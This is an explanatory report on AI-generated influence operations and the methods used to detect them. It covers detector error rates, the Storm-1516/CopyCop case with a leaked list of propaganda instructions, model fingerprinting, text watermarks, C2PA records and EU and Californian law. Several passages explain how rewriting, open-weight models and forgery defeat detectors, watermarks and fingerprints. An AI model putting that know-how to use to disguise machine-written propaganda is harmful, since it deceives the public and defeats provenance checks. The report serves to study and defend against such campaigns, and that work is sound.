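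In *Misunderstanding the harms of online misinformation* (*Nature*, 2024), Budak, Nyhan and colleagues made a related argument about social media in general. They found that most people see little false or inflammatory content, and that a small fringe strongly motivated to seek it out sees most of it. A large view count can therefore mislead, because a million views might come from a million people who each saw a post once or from 10,000 people who each saw it 100 times. In the second case the campaign has far fewer people to persuade, and many of them already agreed with it.

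They concluded that misinformation can still do harm, and they wanted platforms to be held accountable for what happens in that fringe, where the content may encourage people who are already close to violence or to refusing medical treatment. An average over the whole population would hide such harm.

The 2026 cases mostly fit the sceptics' account. Operators produced thousands of posts, and real users ignored nearly all of them. But three things either have changed since 2023 or were left out of the sceptics' argument.

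Laundering misinformation through mainstream outlets gets around the limit on demand, because it reaches people who are only looking for news. A reader of a respectable magazine may find an article by a journalist who does not exist. Sceptics expected people's loyalty to mainstream outlets to protect them, but Bogus Bylines tried to exploit that loyalty. Readers then depend on editors to reject such articles, and about a dozen outlets published them.

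Another is conversation. Simon, Altay and Mercier mentioned that chatbots might befriend people and then feed them misinformation, but set this aside as "entirely speculative". The cloned activist's account has since done something close to it, and the experiments in *Science* have shown that conversation persuades people more than a written message does.

Simon, Altay and Mercier acknowledged that most of their evidence came from rich democracies with competitive media, and that they could not rule out larger effects elsewhere. Several of the 2026 operations targeted countries unlike these, including the Central African Republic, where the operator had a radio station and access to the national broadcaster. People with few other stations to choose from can hear propaganda without seeking it out.

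### False agreement and lost trust

Those who expect greater harm also reply that campaigns do not need to persuade anyone with an argument. A person who sees 30 neighbours apparently agreeing about infected milk may go along with them, even if no single post is convincing. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues based much of their case about AI swarms on this effect. Others think the main damage is a slow loss of trust in all information.

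Faked agreement can only persuade people who see it, and the known campaigns had trouble finding an audience. Trolling Stone's accounts posted most of their comments under the operation's own articles, so they were largely talking to one another. The main exception was a set of comments under music posts by *Rolling Stone* Argentina, which real fans were reading. The magazine had published a critical article about the alleged cult leader. Somebody replied "eh????" to one of these comments, which was under a picture of a musician.

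A careful operator could do better with a smaller audience. Suppose a parents' group has 200 members, 20 of whom post regularly. If an operator adds ten believable accounts that post as often, a third of the regular posters are fake. The campaign would stay in Category One because it affects one community on one platform, but those parents might get a badly distorted picture of what their neighbours think. Low ratings therefore don't disprove this theory. To test it, researchers would have to compare how opinions changed in groups with fake members and in similar groups without them. None of the published cases includes such a comparison.

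The theory about trust is harder to test. Trust in British news was already falling before ChatGPT, and the experiments on the liar's dividend found no measurable loss of trust in the media. But neither finding rules out an effect that builds slowly or began only recently.

Simon, Altay and Mercier warned that alarming reports about AI can themselves make people distrust accurate news. If trust fell faster in the next few years, it would therefore be difficult to tell whether people had lost it because they saw fakes or because they kept hearing about them. Catching more fakes would help if the fakes were to blame, but publicizing every fake caught might further reduce trust if the reports were the cause.

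### Why small effects go unmeasured

A campaign might well have an effect that is too small for any ordinary study to find. Suppose half the public supports a policy, and a campaign raises that to 50.5%. Researchers want to detect the change by comparing a group that was exposed to the campaign with a group that was not. By convention, they accept a 5% risk of reporting a difference when there is none, and want an 80% chance of finding a real one (known as 80% power). The number of people they need in each group is

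n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ is the level of support without the campaign and p₂ is the level with it. The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and the 0.84 from the 80% power. Setting p₁ to 0.5 and p₂ to 0.505 gives about 157,000 people in each group, or 314,000 in total.

The size of the shift appears squared at the bottom of the formula, so halving the effect makes the study four times as large.

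| Shift from 50% | People needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 10 points | 385 |
| 5 points | 1,560 |
| 1 point | 39,000 |
| Half a point | 157,000 |

Experiments like the one with GPT-3 found large effects with a few thousand participants because everyone in the exposed groups read the propaganda, which is unusual outside a survey. If only one person in 20 notices a campaign, and it shifts support among those people by 10 points, the average shift across the group is half a point. Researchers would then need 157,000 people in each group to detect the effect, compared with 385 if everyone had noticed the campaign.

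A shift of half a percentage point can still matter. In an election with ten million voters, it is 50,000 people, and if they switch from one of two candidates to the other, the margin changes by 100,000 votes. A study that finds "no significant effect" in a sample of 2,000 is good evidence against a shift of 10 points but very weak evidence against a shift of half a point. Similarly, the finding that Russian posts had no detectable effect on Americans' opinions in 2016 is evidence against claims that the posts transformed the election, but it can't establish that they changed nothing.

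The sceptics could fairly object that this argument would protect any claim from being refuted. An effect that nobody can detect might be zero, or even negative if clumsy propaganda annoys people. The formula shows only what a study could have found, which is no reason to believe that the missing half point exists.

Waiting for small effects to add up solves only part of the problem. If a campaign lowered trust by half a point every year, the loss after ten years would be five points, which a survey of ordinary size could detect. But by then almost everyone would have been exposed, leaving no unexposed group for comparison. A larger sample also can't correct for people choosing what they read. If those who saw the milk story already distrusted the dairy industry, they would trust it less than other people do even if the story had no effect.

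Social media companies are the most likely to have enough users to solve both problems. A platform could choose several hundred thousand people at random, hide a campaign's posts from half of them, and later survey both groups. But it would first have to identify the campaign, and then let the other half keep seeing its posts.

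## What content reveals about the machine that made it

In the milk story, the agriculture ministry has little evidence beyond four hundred letters. An official who suspected a campaign would probably start by rereading them and guessing which ones a machine had written.

### How well people can tell

Most people are poor at telling whether a machine wrote a text. *Interrupting the Chain* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, 2026) collected 2,438 judgments of news fragments from 504 people. Some fragments came from news outlets and databases of known fake news, and seven language models wrote the rest. Participants used sliders to rate whether a person or a machine had written each fragment and whether it was true.

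Participants correctly identified 58.4% of the AI-written fragments as machine-made, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. When the AI-written news was true, they identified only 44.6% of it, which is worse than guessing. Judgments of origin made within the median time of 34 seconds were right 47.8% of the time, compared with 56.4% for slower ones.

Participants recognised AI text more often when the story was false (58.6%), perhaps because they took implausible claims as a sign that a machine had written it. If so, a site like DCWeekly, which mostly rewrote real news, would have been harder for them to spot than one that published only invented stories.

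People who knew more about fake news were more inclined to suspect a machine but hardly more accurate. Tiredness may also matter, since participants' accuracy at spotting false stories fell from 71% over their first ten fragments to 61% over their third ten, though their accuracy at judging origin stayed about the same. Loth and colleagues call the results on speed and tiredness exploratory because their analysis did not account for the same person giving several answers. The newest model they tested was GPT-4o, which is now several generations old.

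Practice seems to make people much better at detecting AI text. *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks* (2025) found that frequent users detected it accurately. *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* (2026) recounts that five people who worked with language models daily made one error on 300 English articles and beat most detection software. They read whole articles, which give more clues than fragments. By contrast, participants in a Japanese web survey correctly identified human writing only 31.5% of the time. A ministry could hire a few experienced readers to check its letters, but a platform that receives millions of posts a day needs software.

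### How detectors work

One kind of detector measures how predictable a text is. A language model writes by estimating the probability of each possible next token (a word or part of a word), so another model can go through a finished text and calculate how likely each choice was. The simplest score is the average

s = (1 ÷ n) × Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

where n is the number of tokens and p is the probability of token xᵢ given the ones before it. After "the farmer milked the", a model gives "cow" a high probability and "accountant" a very low one. Machine text tends to contain more of the likely choices, so it scores higher. But a person who writes plain, conventional prose also scores high.

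An unusual subject can make even machine text look surprising. Binoculars, a widely used open detector, tries to correct for this by using two language models. It measures how surprising the text is to the first model, then divides that by how surprising the second model's predictions for the same passage are to the first.

A second approach is to train a classifier. Developers give it many texts labelled "human" or "machine", and it learns patterns that separate them, including some that nobody has described. The commercial detectors Pangram and GPTZero work this way. A classifier may do badly on a language, subject or AI model missing from its training examples.

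In a rewriting test, the investigator asks a language model to improve a text and measures how much the model changes it, on the theory that models alter machine-written text less than human writing. These tests take longer, but they work even when the investigator can't see the model's probabilities.

Every detection method requires someone to choose the score at which a text is flagged. A lower threshold catches more machine writing but also raises the false positive rate, the share of human-written texts flagged as machine-written.

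Detectors for pictures, sound and video are mostly trained classifiers too. They look for traces such as unnatural noise between neighbouring pixels, or lips that do not match the speech. These traces can disappear when websites compress and resize uploads, or when people share screenshots and recordings of recordings. A good result on original files is therefore weak evidence that a detector will work on the copies that reach the public.

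### Short, edited and translated text

Commercial text detectors do very well under good conditions. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) tested Pangram and GPTZero on 200 human texts and 200 texts from recent models, and neither made a mistake. But a detector with a false positive rate of 1.5% would classify 200 human texts correctly about one time in 20, so a perfect score on 200 texts can't rule out a false positive rate that would matter on a large platform.

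Short AI texts are much harder to detect. In *How Short Is Too Short?*, Janga and Zhan (2026) tested Binoculars and two simpler predictability scores on passages of 10 to 200 tokens, with machine text from two open-weight models. The middle column below shows how much AI text Binoculars caught when each length had its own threshold, set to flag 5% of human passages. The last column shows how many human passages it flagged when the threshold came from 200-token texts.

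| Length in tokens | AI text caught | Human text wrongly flagged with the 200-token threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 11% | 29% |
| 20 | 13% | 24% |
| 50 | 22% | 17% |
| 100 | 29% | 19% |
| 200 | 59% | 7% |

The score is an average, and averages over a few tokens vary more, just as ten coin tosses come up 70% heads far more often than 200 tosses do. If the average score for human text stays the same at every length, the false positive rate at length n is

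1 − Φ(z × √(n ÷ n₀))

where n₀ is the length used to set the threshold, Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and z is 1.645 for an intended rate of 5%. For n₀ = 200 and n = 10, this gives 36%, somewhat above the 29% that Janga and Zhan measured. The simplest predictability score went wrong in the other direction. Short human passages looked less predictable than long ones, so the 200-token threshold flagged only 1% of them, but at the cost of missing more machine text.

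Janga and Zhan propose that a detector should return "not enough text" when it can't catch a reasonable share of AI writing at a given length. If that share were set at 80%, none of their three detectors would classify text at any length they tried. They estimated that the simplest score would need about 1,100 tokens. Many social media posts have fewer than 50.

Edited text is also difficult to classify, because whether a machine wrote it may have no yes-or-no answer. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, tested two detectors on essays and scientific texts that people had written with a language model. An open version of Pangram flagged 94% of them, and Binoculars flagged only 34%. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) found that commercial detectors rarely labeled college application essays "AI" if they were submitted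 before ChatGPT existed, but that false positives became much more common when the label "mixed" also counted as AI.

AI-text detectors can also cast suspicion on the wrong people. According to *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026), Pangram flagged 64% to 80% of research abstracts with only light AI edits, and GPTZero flagged 38% to 49%. But more than 96% of AI text reworked to sound human got past both. A farmer who used a chatbot to correct his grammar could therefore face more suspicion than an operator who disguised AI-written text.

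Human editing alone can change whether a detector labels a text as AI-written. In *Style as a Confound*, Park, Jeong and Kim (2026) tested detectors on manuscripts that researchers who were not native English speakers had sent to an editing company. On those from 2018 to 2022, which they treated as human-written, 13 detectors had false positive rates from 0% to 100%. After corrections by the company's editors, who were native speakers and were not allowed to have AI rewrite the text, the rate fell from 16.7% to 7.6% for MAGE, a classifier, but rose from 25.2% to 31.6% for Fast-DetectGPT, a predictability detector. The manuscripts' authors and arguments had not changed, so the detectors must have been reacting partly to style. Park and colleagues used each detector as its makers supplied it, and better thresholds would probably have removed some of the worst results.

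Detectors miss far more machine text in languages other than English. Visokay and colleagues found that the open version of Pangram caught 36% of it and the commercial version 71%. *Luminol-AIDetect* (2026) compared detectors in 18 languages and found that common predictability methods "largely collapse", especially in scripts such as Arabic, Chinese and Cyrillic. One reason is that the models behind these methods break words in such scripts into many small pieces, which makes the probabilities less stable. *Luminol-AIDetect* introduces a method that shuffles a text and measures how much its predictability changes, which missed only about 9% of machine text on average. But *DetectRL-X* (2026), another multilingual test, found that many detectors with good overall scores did much worse when they were allowed very few false positives. Several of the campaigns that Anthropic exposed used Bengali,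 Persian or Russian, so a detector with high accuracy in English might still have missed them.

Good detectors also disagree with each other. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) ran GPTZero on 1,000 articles, half of which Pangram had labeled AI and half human. The two disagreed on 118. Pangram had labeled 108 of those AI, while GPTZero labeled them human, and nobody knew which was right.

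### A million posts

Even a good detector can be wrong about most of what it flags when machine text is rare. Suppose that 1% of a million posts are synthetic, and that a detector catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It flags

10,000 × 0.90 = 9,000 posts correctly

990,000 × 0.01 = 9,900 posts wrongly

so a flagged post is slightly more likely to be human than synthetic. The detector has not malfunctioned. Human posts outnumber synthetic ones by 99 to 1, so a small share of them is still a large number.

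The result depends heavily on the false positive rate, which can be higher in use than in tests. Visokay and colleagues set their two open detectors to flag 1% of human text in standard test collections. On English web pages from before 2022, almost all of which must be human-written, the detectors flagged 4.5% and 3.0%. The commercial version of Pangram flagged only 2 of 20,100 old pages, or about 0.01%.

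| Detector applied to a million posts, 1% of them synthetic | Flagged correctly | Flagged wrongly | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 90%, wrongly flags 1% | 9,000 | 9,900 | 48% |
| Catches 90%, wrongly flags 3% | 9,000 | 29,700 | 23% |
| Catches 22%, wrongly flags 5% (Binoculars at 50 tokens) | 2,200 | 49,500 | 4% |
| Catches 90%, wrongly flags 0.01% | 9,000 | 99 | 99% |

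The last row shows that the problem is solvable in principle. But Visokay and colleagues tested pages of at least 500 characters, so a platform can't assume the same rate for two-sentence posts. *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* cites an audit of four detectors on everyday writing. Only one, a commercial system, remained useful when the auditors allowed it to flag no more than 0.5% of human text.

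Judging accounts instead of posts would solve this problem only if the detector's errors were independent. A detector that errs once in a hundred posts would then rarely err on ten posts by the same person. But someone whose plain style triggers the detector once will probably trigger it again, and Visokay and colleagues found that false positives clustered on particular websites, apparently because of their page templates.

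The same detector is much more useful for counting. In the example it flagged 18,900 posts, or 1.89% of the million. An analyst who knows both error rates can work back to the true share:

(0.0189 − 0.01) ÷ (0.90 − 0.01) = 0.01

That is exactly the 1% at the start, although nobody knows which flagged posts are synthetic. The estimate depends on accurate error rates. If the detector really flags 1.5% of human posts, the same 18,900 flags would mean that only about 0.44% of posts were synthetic.

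Visokay and colleagues used a more elaborate form of this correction on 5.1 million web pages. They estimated that in August 2026 about 24% of pages that automated programs can collect contained AI-written or AI-edited text. They also cite the newspaper study, which found AI use in roughly 9% of American newspaper articles, mostly in small local papers. Most of these pages and articles presumably have nothing to do with influence operations. Small businesses use AI to describe their services, for example, and people writing in a second language use it to correct mistakes.

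AI use is therefore not proof of deceit. Suppose a campaign wrote 500 of the 10,000 synthetic posts in the example. The detector would catch about 450 of them, but it would flag 18,900 posts in total, so only 2.4% of the flagged posts would belong to the campaign. The detector would also miss anything the operators paid people to write, such as Dark Clark's research articles.

### Instructions left in the text

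Investigators can learn much more from a large collection of texts already linked to one campaign. For *Propaganda Forensics*, Icard, Vuichard and colleagues (2026) gathered 2,646 French articles from 84 websites that posed as news outlets. VIGINUM, the French agency that monitors foreign digital interference, and Insikt Group, the research arm of the security company Recorded Future, had linked the sites to Storm-1516, a pro-Russian influence operation, and its CopyCop website network. The sites were disappearing as the campaign became public, so the collection contains only the articles the researchers could still reach.

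For comparison, the researchers took 2,385 human-written articles on similar subjects that the French press group SIPA Ouest-France had published in the same twelve months. They then looked for signs of how the campaign had made its articles.

The plainest signs were a language model's remarks to the operator, which the operator had published by mistake. The researchers searched for them with another language model and found some on 50 of the 84 sites. In 115 articles the model had commented on its task, for example by noting that the original story did not mention President Macron. In 81 it had adopted an expert persona, often one with "over 30 years of experience", and 42 contained stray English. These 238 articles made up 9% of the collection. The researchers did not check the search against a hand-labelled sample, so the counts are approximate.

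One article, about the Jeffrey Epstein scandal, opened with a complete checklist in which the model reported on ten instructions. They had told it to

1. extract the main text of an existing article;
2. rewrite it in French;
3. make it different while keeping the essence and the people in it;
4. leave out any mention of other media;
5. condemn Macron and his government;
6. condemn Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky;
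7. condemn Ukraine's military leadership;
8. dwell on France's economic problems if the original mentioned them;
9. speak well of Vladimir Putin;
10. add nobody who was not in the original.

The Epstein article had nothing to do with the French economy. The model's output listed the eighth instruction as not applicable, then described adding some economic criticism anyway.

A detector could have estimated only the probability that a machine wrote the article. The checklist also shows what slant the operators wanted and that they started from other people's journalism. The checklist came from a single article, so Icard and colleagues looked for its effects across the whole collection.

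If the model was rewriting a limited stock of stories according to fixed rules, the articles should repeat one another. After removing exact duplicates, the researchers found that nearly 10% of the campaign's articles shared more than half their sentences with another article in the collection, compared with 2.5% of the genuine ones. AI therefore does not always remove the repeated wording that exposed earlier campaigns.

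An instruction to leave out other media should also reduce quotation. The share of sentences containing a quotation averaged 32% per article in the genuine press and 11% in the campaign's articles. The campaign's articles were also more subjective and more negative, and by one measure their negativity rose towards the end. The researchers did not test whether the articles praised Putin or kept to the people in the originals.

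These differences are linked to the machine because they match instructions the operators are known to have given it. The differences alone would not show that a machine was involved, since human propagandists also quote little and condemn a lot. Icard and colleagues also acknowledge that the two collections differ in authorship, purpose and publisher all at once.

### Which model wrote the articles

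Insikt Group had already concluded that the operators ran models from Meta's open-weight Llama 3 family on their own computers, including versions that others had altered to remove refusals. Icard and colleagues tested this conclusion by having Llama 3 models rewrite the articles. If a Llama 3 model had written them, Llama 3 models should change them less than they change genuine journalism.

They had seven models rewrite every article in both collections, using seven differently worded requests, which comes to about a quarter of a million rewrites. They scored each one as

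similarity = 1 − (edits needed to turn one text into the other ÷ length of the longer text)

where an edit inserts, deletes or replaces a single character. Turning "milk" into "silk" takes one edit in four characters, so the similarity is 0.75.

| Models doing the rewriting | Which articles they changed less |
|---|---|
| Three Llama 3 models that Insikt Group suspected | The campaign's |
| Mistral and Zephyr, which is based on Mistral | The campaign's, with the largest gap for Mistral |
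| Qwen | No clear difference |
| Gemma | The genuine press |

All three Llama models matched the prediction, which supports Insikt Group's conclusion. But Mistral, which nobody had suspected, matched it best. The operators may have used Mistral models as well, or Llama and Mistral models may edit French similarly. The test can't distinguish between these explanations, and it compared only the seven models the researchers had chosen.

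The results are averages over thousands of articles. The collection an article came from explained only about 2% of the variation in how much the models changed it, so the test would be a poor way to judge any single article. The test is also slow, averaging 95 hours per model on a specialised processor.

### Model fingerprints

Classifiers offer a faster way to identify a model. A model's fingerprint is the set of unintended regularities in its output, such as frequent use of certain words, sentence patterns or headings. A watermark, by contrast, is a signal that someone adds deliberately. *Implicit Identity Technologies for LLMs* (Liu, Wang et al., 2026) advises treating a match between a text and a fingerprint as probabilistic evidence, because the regularities also vary with the request and the model's settings.

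How much a fingerprint reveals depends on which models an investigator needs to tell apart. Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026), in *Every Model Leaves a Trace*, collected answers to 799 prompts and trained classifiers to identify the model behind each one using layout and punctuation, grammar, word choice, and a numerical representation of meaning.

Random guessing is right 50% of the time with two candidates and 12.5% of the time with eight, so the raw percentages below are not directly comparable. The last column corrects for this by rescaling accuracy so that guessing scores 0% and perfect classification scores 100%.

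| Models to tell apart | Correct answers | Correct by guessing | Progress from guessing to perfection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight models from different families | 81% | 12.5% | 79% |
| Two models from the Llama family | 61–72% | 50% | 23–44% |
| A Llama model adapted to mathematics at two neighbouring strengths | Close to 50% | 50% | Close to 0% |

Accuracy falls steeply as the candidates become more alike. The hardest Llama pair to tell apart was a small and a large model from the same generation. For the last row, the researchers gave a Llama model extra training in mathematics and then varied how strongly that training affected it. The fully adapted version was easier to tell from the original, but each small step was almost undetectable.

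A classifier can sometimes tell even related models apart. Developers often produce a smaller model by distillation, training it to imitate a larger one. Modarres and colleagues tested three such pairs, and the classifier distinguished the smaller model from the larger one 75% to 99.6% of the time, so distillation had evidently left its own traces.

In tests, models' fingerprints partly survived changes to the text. A language model paraphrased each answer, then the layout, punctuation, capital letters and some words from both ends were removed. Accuracy among the eight model families fell from 81% to 56%, still far above guessing. With only 50 words of the altered text, it fell to between 22% and 27%. Classifiers trained on English answers identified the right model 35% of the time in Persian and 39% in Chinese.

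The most discouraging result for investigating influence operations is that the classifier's accuracy depended on the task. It identified the right model 95% of the time when the models wrote arguments or advice, but only 36% when they rewrote a text and 39% when they combined several sources, because the source material left less room for each model's characteristic patterns. CopyCop, DCWeekly and the Malaysian news site all rewrote other people's articles. An investigator with thousands of articles from one operation could still pool many weak results if the same model had written them all.

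The classifier can also choose only from the eight models it knows, so it would attribute text from a ninth to one of those eight. Investigators also can't assume that a fingerprint is genuine. *Forging LLM Authorship Fingerprints with Targeted Rewriting* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that classifiers were right 86% of the time on unaltered text, but deliberate rewriting made them name a chosen wrong model in about 61% of cases.

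A fingerprint is most useful for deciding where to look next. If it points to a model that runs only on its developer's computers, an investigator can ask the developer to search its records for the text, which may confirm the match or show that it was wrong. That check does not work for an open-weight model such as Llama 3, as in the CopyCop case, because other people can run the model on their own computers.

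## Watermarks and signed records of origin

Developers can deliberately mark a model's output, in addition to the fingerprint the model leaves by accident. A watermark is a signal in the content itself, such as a slight bias in word choice. A provenance record is signed data, attached to a file, about how the file was made and edited. A language model's watermark is added as the model generates text, so the ministry could check the four hundred letters for one only if the developer had set up watermarking beforehand.

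### Counting green words

Text watermarks work by steering choices that hardly matter to the reader. Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, set out one of the best-known methods. Models write in tokens, but the examples here treat each word as one token. At each word,

1. a secret key and the previous word together set a random-number generator;
2. the generator marks a share γ (gamma) of the vocabulary "green";
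3. the software adds a small bonus to the scores of the green words, and the model then picks a word as usual.

After "the farmer milked the", "cow" is so much likelier than the alternatives that the model will write it whether or not it is green. But after "the inspectors were", many words would fit, and the bonus often determines which one the model writes. A simpler version of the method banned every word that wasn't green, which could have stopped a model from writing "Obama" after "Barack".

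Someone with the key can check a text without access to the model. The detector works out the green list for each position, counts the green words g among the T words of the text, and calculates

z = (g − γT) ÷ √(Tγ(1 − γ))

A writer who doesn't know the key will use about γT green words by chance. The formula's denominator is the standard deviation of that count, so z measures how many standard deviations the actual count lies above γT.

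If γ is 0.25 and half the words in a marked text are green, a 24-word post has 12 green words, compared with 6 expected by chance, and z is about 2.8. A 200-word article has 100, compared with 50 expected, and z is about 8.2. The share of green words is the same in both, but a share that high is much less likely to arise by chance in 200 words than in 24.

Kirchenbauer and colleagues flag a text when z exceeds 4, which they calculate would happen with human writing about three times in 100,000. At that threshold, the detector catches the article but misses the post, which would have to be about twice as long to be flagged. If a platform lowered the threshold enough to catch the post, it would also wrongly flag about 7,000 of every million 24-word human posts, because that many have 12 or more green words by chance.

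In tests on 200-token passages, with half the vocabulary green, the method detected 98.4% at the stricter threshold. It mostly missed predictable passages, such as text the model had memorised, where the bonus had little effect on which tokens the model chose.

Watermark detectors have a great advantage over detectors for unmarked text because their false positive rate does not depend on the writer's style. A farmer who writes plain, conventional English uses no more green words than a novelist. Repetition is an exception. If "Obama" happens to be green after "Barack", an article that uses the full name thirty times will contain thirty green words from that name alone, so Kirchenbauer and colleagues suggest counting each repeated phrase only once.

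Editing weakens the signal faster than one might expect, because each word also sets the green list for the next. If an editor replaces 50 scattered words in the 200-word article, about 100 words return to the 25% chance of being green. The expected count falls to

100 × 0.5 + 100 × 0.25 = 75

and z falls from 8.2 to about 4.1, so changing a quarter of the words has halved the score.

### SynthID and the marks in use

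SynthID is Google DeepMind's family of watermarks for text, pictures, sound and video. The text version replaces the green list with a knockout tournament. The software draws candidate words according to the model's own probabilities, then scores them using the key and the last few words. It compares the candidates in pairs over several rounds, and the model writes the winner. Likely words appear more often among the candidates, so they still win more often.

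Google has marked text from Gemini, its language model, this way since 2024, according to Every's *How Claude’s Text Watermarks Work*. Anthropic announced a version of the same method for new Claude models in *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026). The company marks text worldwide because it has no durable way to limit the mark to Europe, where the law requires it.

OpenAI took a narrower approach with its own text watermark, textGrain. In October 2026 it announced that it would mark text from ChatGPT and Codex, its coding tool, for eligible users in the European Union over the following weeks. Businesses elsewhere that build on its models can switch the mark on, but it is off by default. OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* describes text watermarking as an early technology with significant limitations.

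*OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* (Rijo, 2026) reports the company's own figures for its detector. At a false positive rate of 1%, the detector found the watermark in about 80% of 200-token passages on psychology and about 95% of 400-token ones. It did substantially worse on mathematics, which leaves less choice of words. The most important result for influence operations is that detection fell to 17% after 25% of the words were changed, since their staff often rework what a model writes.

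Even a 17% detection rate could help an investigator who has many articles from one source. If 100 articles on a suspicious website came from a watermarked model and the operator's staff changed a quarter of the words in each, the detector would flag about 17, compared with about one in 100 human-written articles. No single flag would be reliable, but 17 would be far too many to explain by chance, provided the articles were not copies of one another.

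Marks in pictures and video are easier for the public to check. Google opened its SynthID detector for both worldwide on 7 October 2026 and plans to cover content from Apple's models soon, according to *Google's SynthID AI content detector expands globally* (Romero, 2026). *Google SynthID Detector Verifies OpenAI and Nvidia Content* (Voss, 2026) reports that the detector already recognises content from Google, OpenAI and Nvidia and handles more than a million requests a day. It can also show which part of a partly edited picture carries the mark, which helps to separate a retouched photograph from an invented one. But it finds only the marks of Google and its partners, so a picture from any other generator produces the same "no mark found" result as a genuine photograph.

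### What a text mark shows, and to whom

Anthropic states that its watermark can show only that Claude was probably involved in a text at some point. The mark can't distinguish an article Claude wrote from one Claude heavily edited, and it contains no information about the user.

Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) warned that press releases written by press officers could carry an AI watermark if the officers use Claude to tidy up, translate or format them. The risk is small for light proofreading, where Claude chooses only a few of the words, but real for translation, where it chooses all of them. If a Polish-speaking farm worker used Claude to translate his letter to the ministry, the whole letter would be marked even though the opinions in it were entirely his own.

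Outsiders also have trouble confirming that a watermark exists. In *Watermark Claims Under Test*, Desyatirikov (2026) tested, without the key, whether Claude's text carried one. In the basic test, a model copied a sentence containing a string of digits, then chose one of four fruits. Because the watermark depends on the preceding text, changing the digits should shift the model's preference among the fruits.

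Ten versions of a published test found no sign of a watermark in a Claude model that Anthropic described as watermarked. A redesigned test found a shift in that model and none in two others that Anthropic listed at the time as unwatermarked. But the watermarked model had refused 44% of the requests, and it refused some strings of digits more often than others, so the result was inconclusive under the rules Desyatirikov had set beforehand. By 8 November, Anthropic listed the other two models as watermarked. One of them then showed a shift of the same size without refusing any requests, which makes a watermark the more likely explanation, although an open-weight model with no watermark produced a shift just as large.

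For now, a regulator who wants to know whether a company marks its text needs the company's help, as does an editor checking a doubtful article. In August Anthropic promised a detection service for text but had not settled the details. OpenAI gives its text detector only to researchers and expert organisations it has approved, citing the risk of missed marks and false positives.

### Signed records

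The main standard for provenance records comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group. Camera makers, developers of photo-editing programs and AI companies use the standard.

When a camera or program creates a file, it writes a list of statements, such as the name of the tool, the time and whether AI was involved. It then calculates a hash, a short code derived from the content. It signs the statements and the hash with a private key, and attaches a certificate that identifies the key's owner. Anyone can use free software to check the signature and recalculate the hash, which won't match the signed one if someone has altered the content. An editing program that supports the standard can add its own signed record that refers to the earlier one, so the file's history stays with it.

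The company behind the tool usually signs the record, and the person using the tool can remain anonymous. For instance, the record that Claude attaches to a picture lists Claude as the tool that made or processed the file but contains no information about the user.

A valid signature also doesn't prove that the content is true. The milk campaign could publish a genuine, signed photograph of sick cows with the name of the wrong farm. The record would confirm that the picture came from a camera and was unaltered, and readers might then trust the caption too. Likewise, the teachers in Lima could have produced signed photographs of the school event that Russian operators had tricked them into holding.

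Signed records of origin are easy to lose. A screenshot copies only what is on the screen, and many websites discard attached data when they compress an upload. A file that has lost its record looks like most genuine pictures, which never had one, so a missing record is not evidence of forgery. For this reason, OpenAI puts both a C2PA record and a SynthID watermark on its pictures. It says the record can hold more information, while the watermark can help preserve a signal of the picture's origin as it moves between services.

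Even when a mark survives, viewers benefit only if the platform displays it. In October 2025 the *Washington Post* uploaded an AI-made video with a C2PA record to eight social media platforms, and only YouTube gave viewers any sign that it was artificial. The same month Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, reported posting 516 AI-made images and videos on large platforms, which labelled only about 30% of them. Both tests used material from well-known generators and made no attempt to disguise it, so platforms would probably do worse against a careful operator. Both tests took place before the laws below applied, and platforms may have improved since.

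### Missing and forged marks

The software that runs a language model adds the watermark as it picks each word. Users can't interfere with that step when a company runs the model on its own computers, but an operator who runs an open-weight model can leave it out. The CopyCop websites, which Insikt Group traced to altered versions of Meta's Llama 3, could therefore have kept publishing unmarked text under any of these schemes.

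Someone can also add a watermark to content that AI didn't generate. Liu and colleagues list forgery alongside removal among the attacks a watermark must withstand. A forged watermark on genuine footage could help a politician more than a denial would. The liar's dividend depends on doubt, and a public detector would appear to confirm the false claim that the footage is AI-generated. Light editing with an AI tool creates a similar problem without forgery, because a real photograph with a retouched sky may carry a genuine watermark.

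If honest companies and newspapers reliably label their AI content, readers will get used to seeing labels, and some may start to assume that anything without one is human-made and trustworthy. A campaign using a model that doesn't mark its output would benefit from that assumption.

### The law in December 2026

Article 50 of the EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, covers marking. Its rules took effect on 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gave companies four more months to add machine-readable marks to systems already on the market. The extension ended on 2 December and did not cover the article's other duties (WSGR Data Advisor, 2026). California's AI Transparency Act began to apply in the same week of August.

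| Law | Who has to act | What they have to do | From |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50(2) | Companies that provide generative AI | Mark synthetic text, pictures, sound and video so that software can recognise them | 2 August 2026, or 2 December for older systems |
| EU AI Act, Article 50(4) | Organisations and professionals who use it | Disclose deepfakes, and AI text that informs the public on matters of public interest | 2 August 2026 |
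| California's AI Transparency Act | Providers of generative AI with over a million monthly users | Put hidden disclosures in pictures, sound and video, offer visible labels, and provide a free detection tool | 2 August 2026 |
| California's 2025 amendment | Large online platforms | Show users the provenance data in a file, and not knowingly remove it | 1 January 2027 |

The Californian law does not cover text, so it would not have applied to the letters to the ministry or the articles by invented journalists. The amendment is the only rule in the table aimed directly at platforms that strip records, and it has not yet taken effect.

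In Europe, a voluntary Code of Practice sets out how to comply with the law. About 190 organisations had signed it by the end of July, according to CADE's *EU transparency code for AI-generated content signed by 190 signatories*. Companies that don't sign can use other methods but should be able to explain how those comply. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray.

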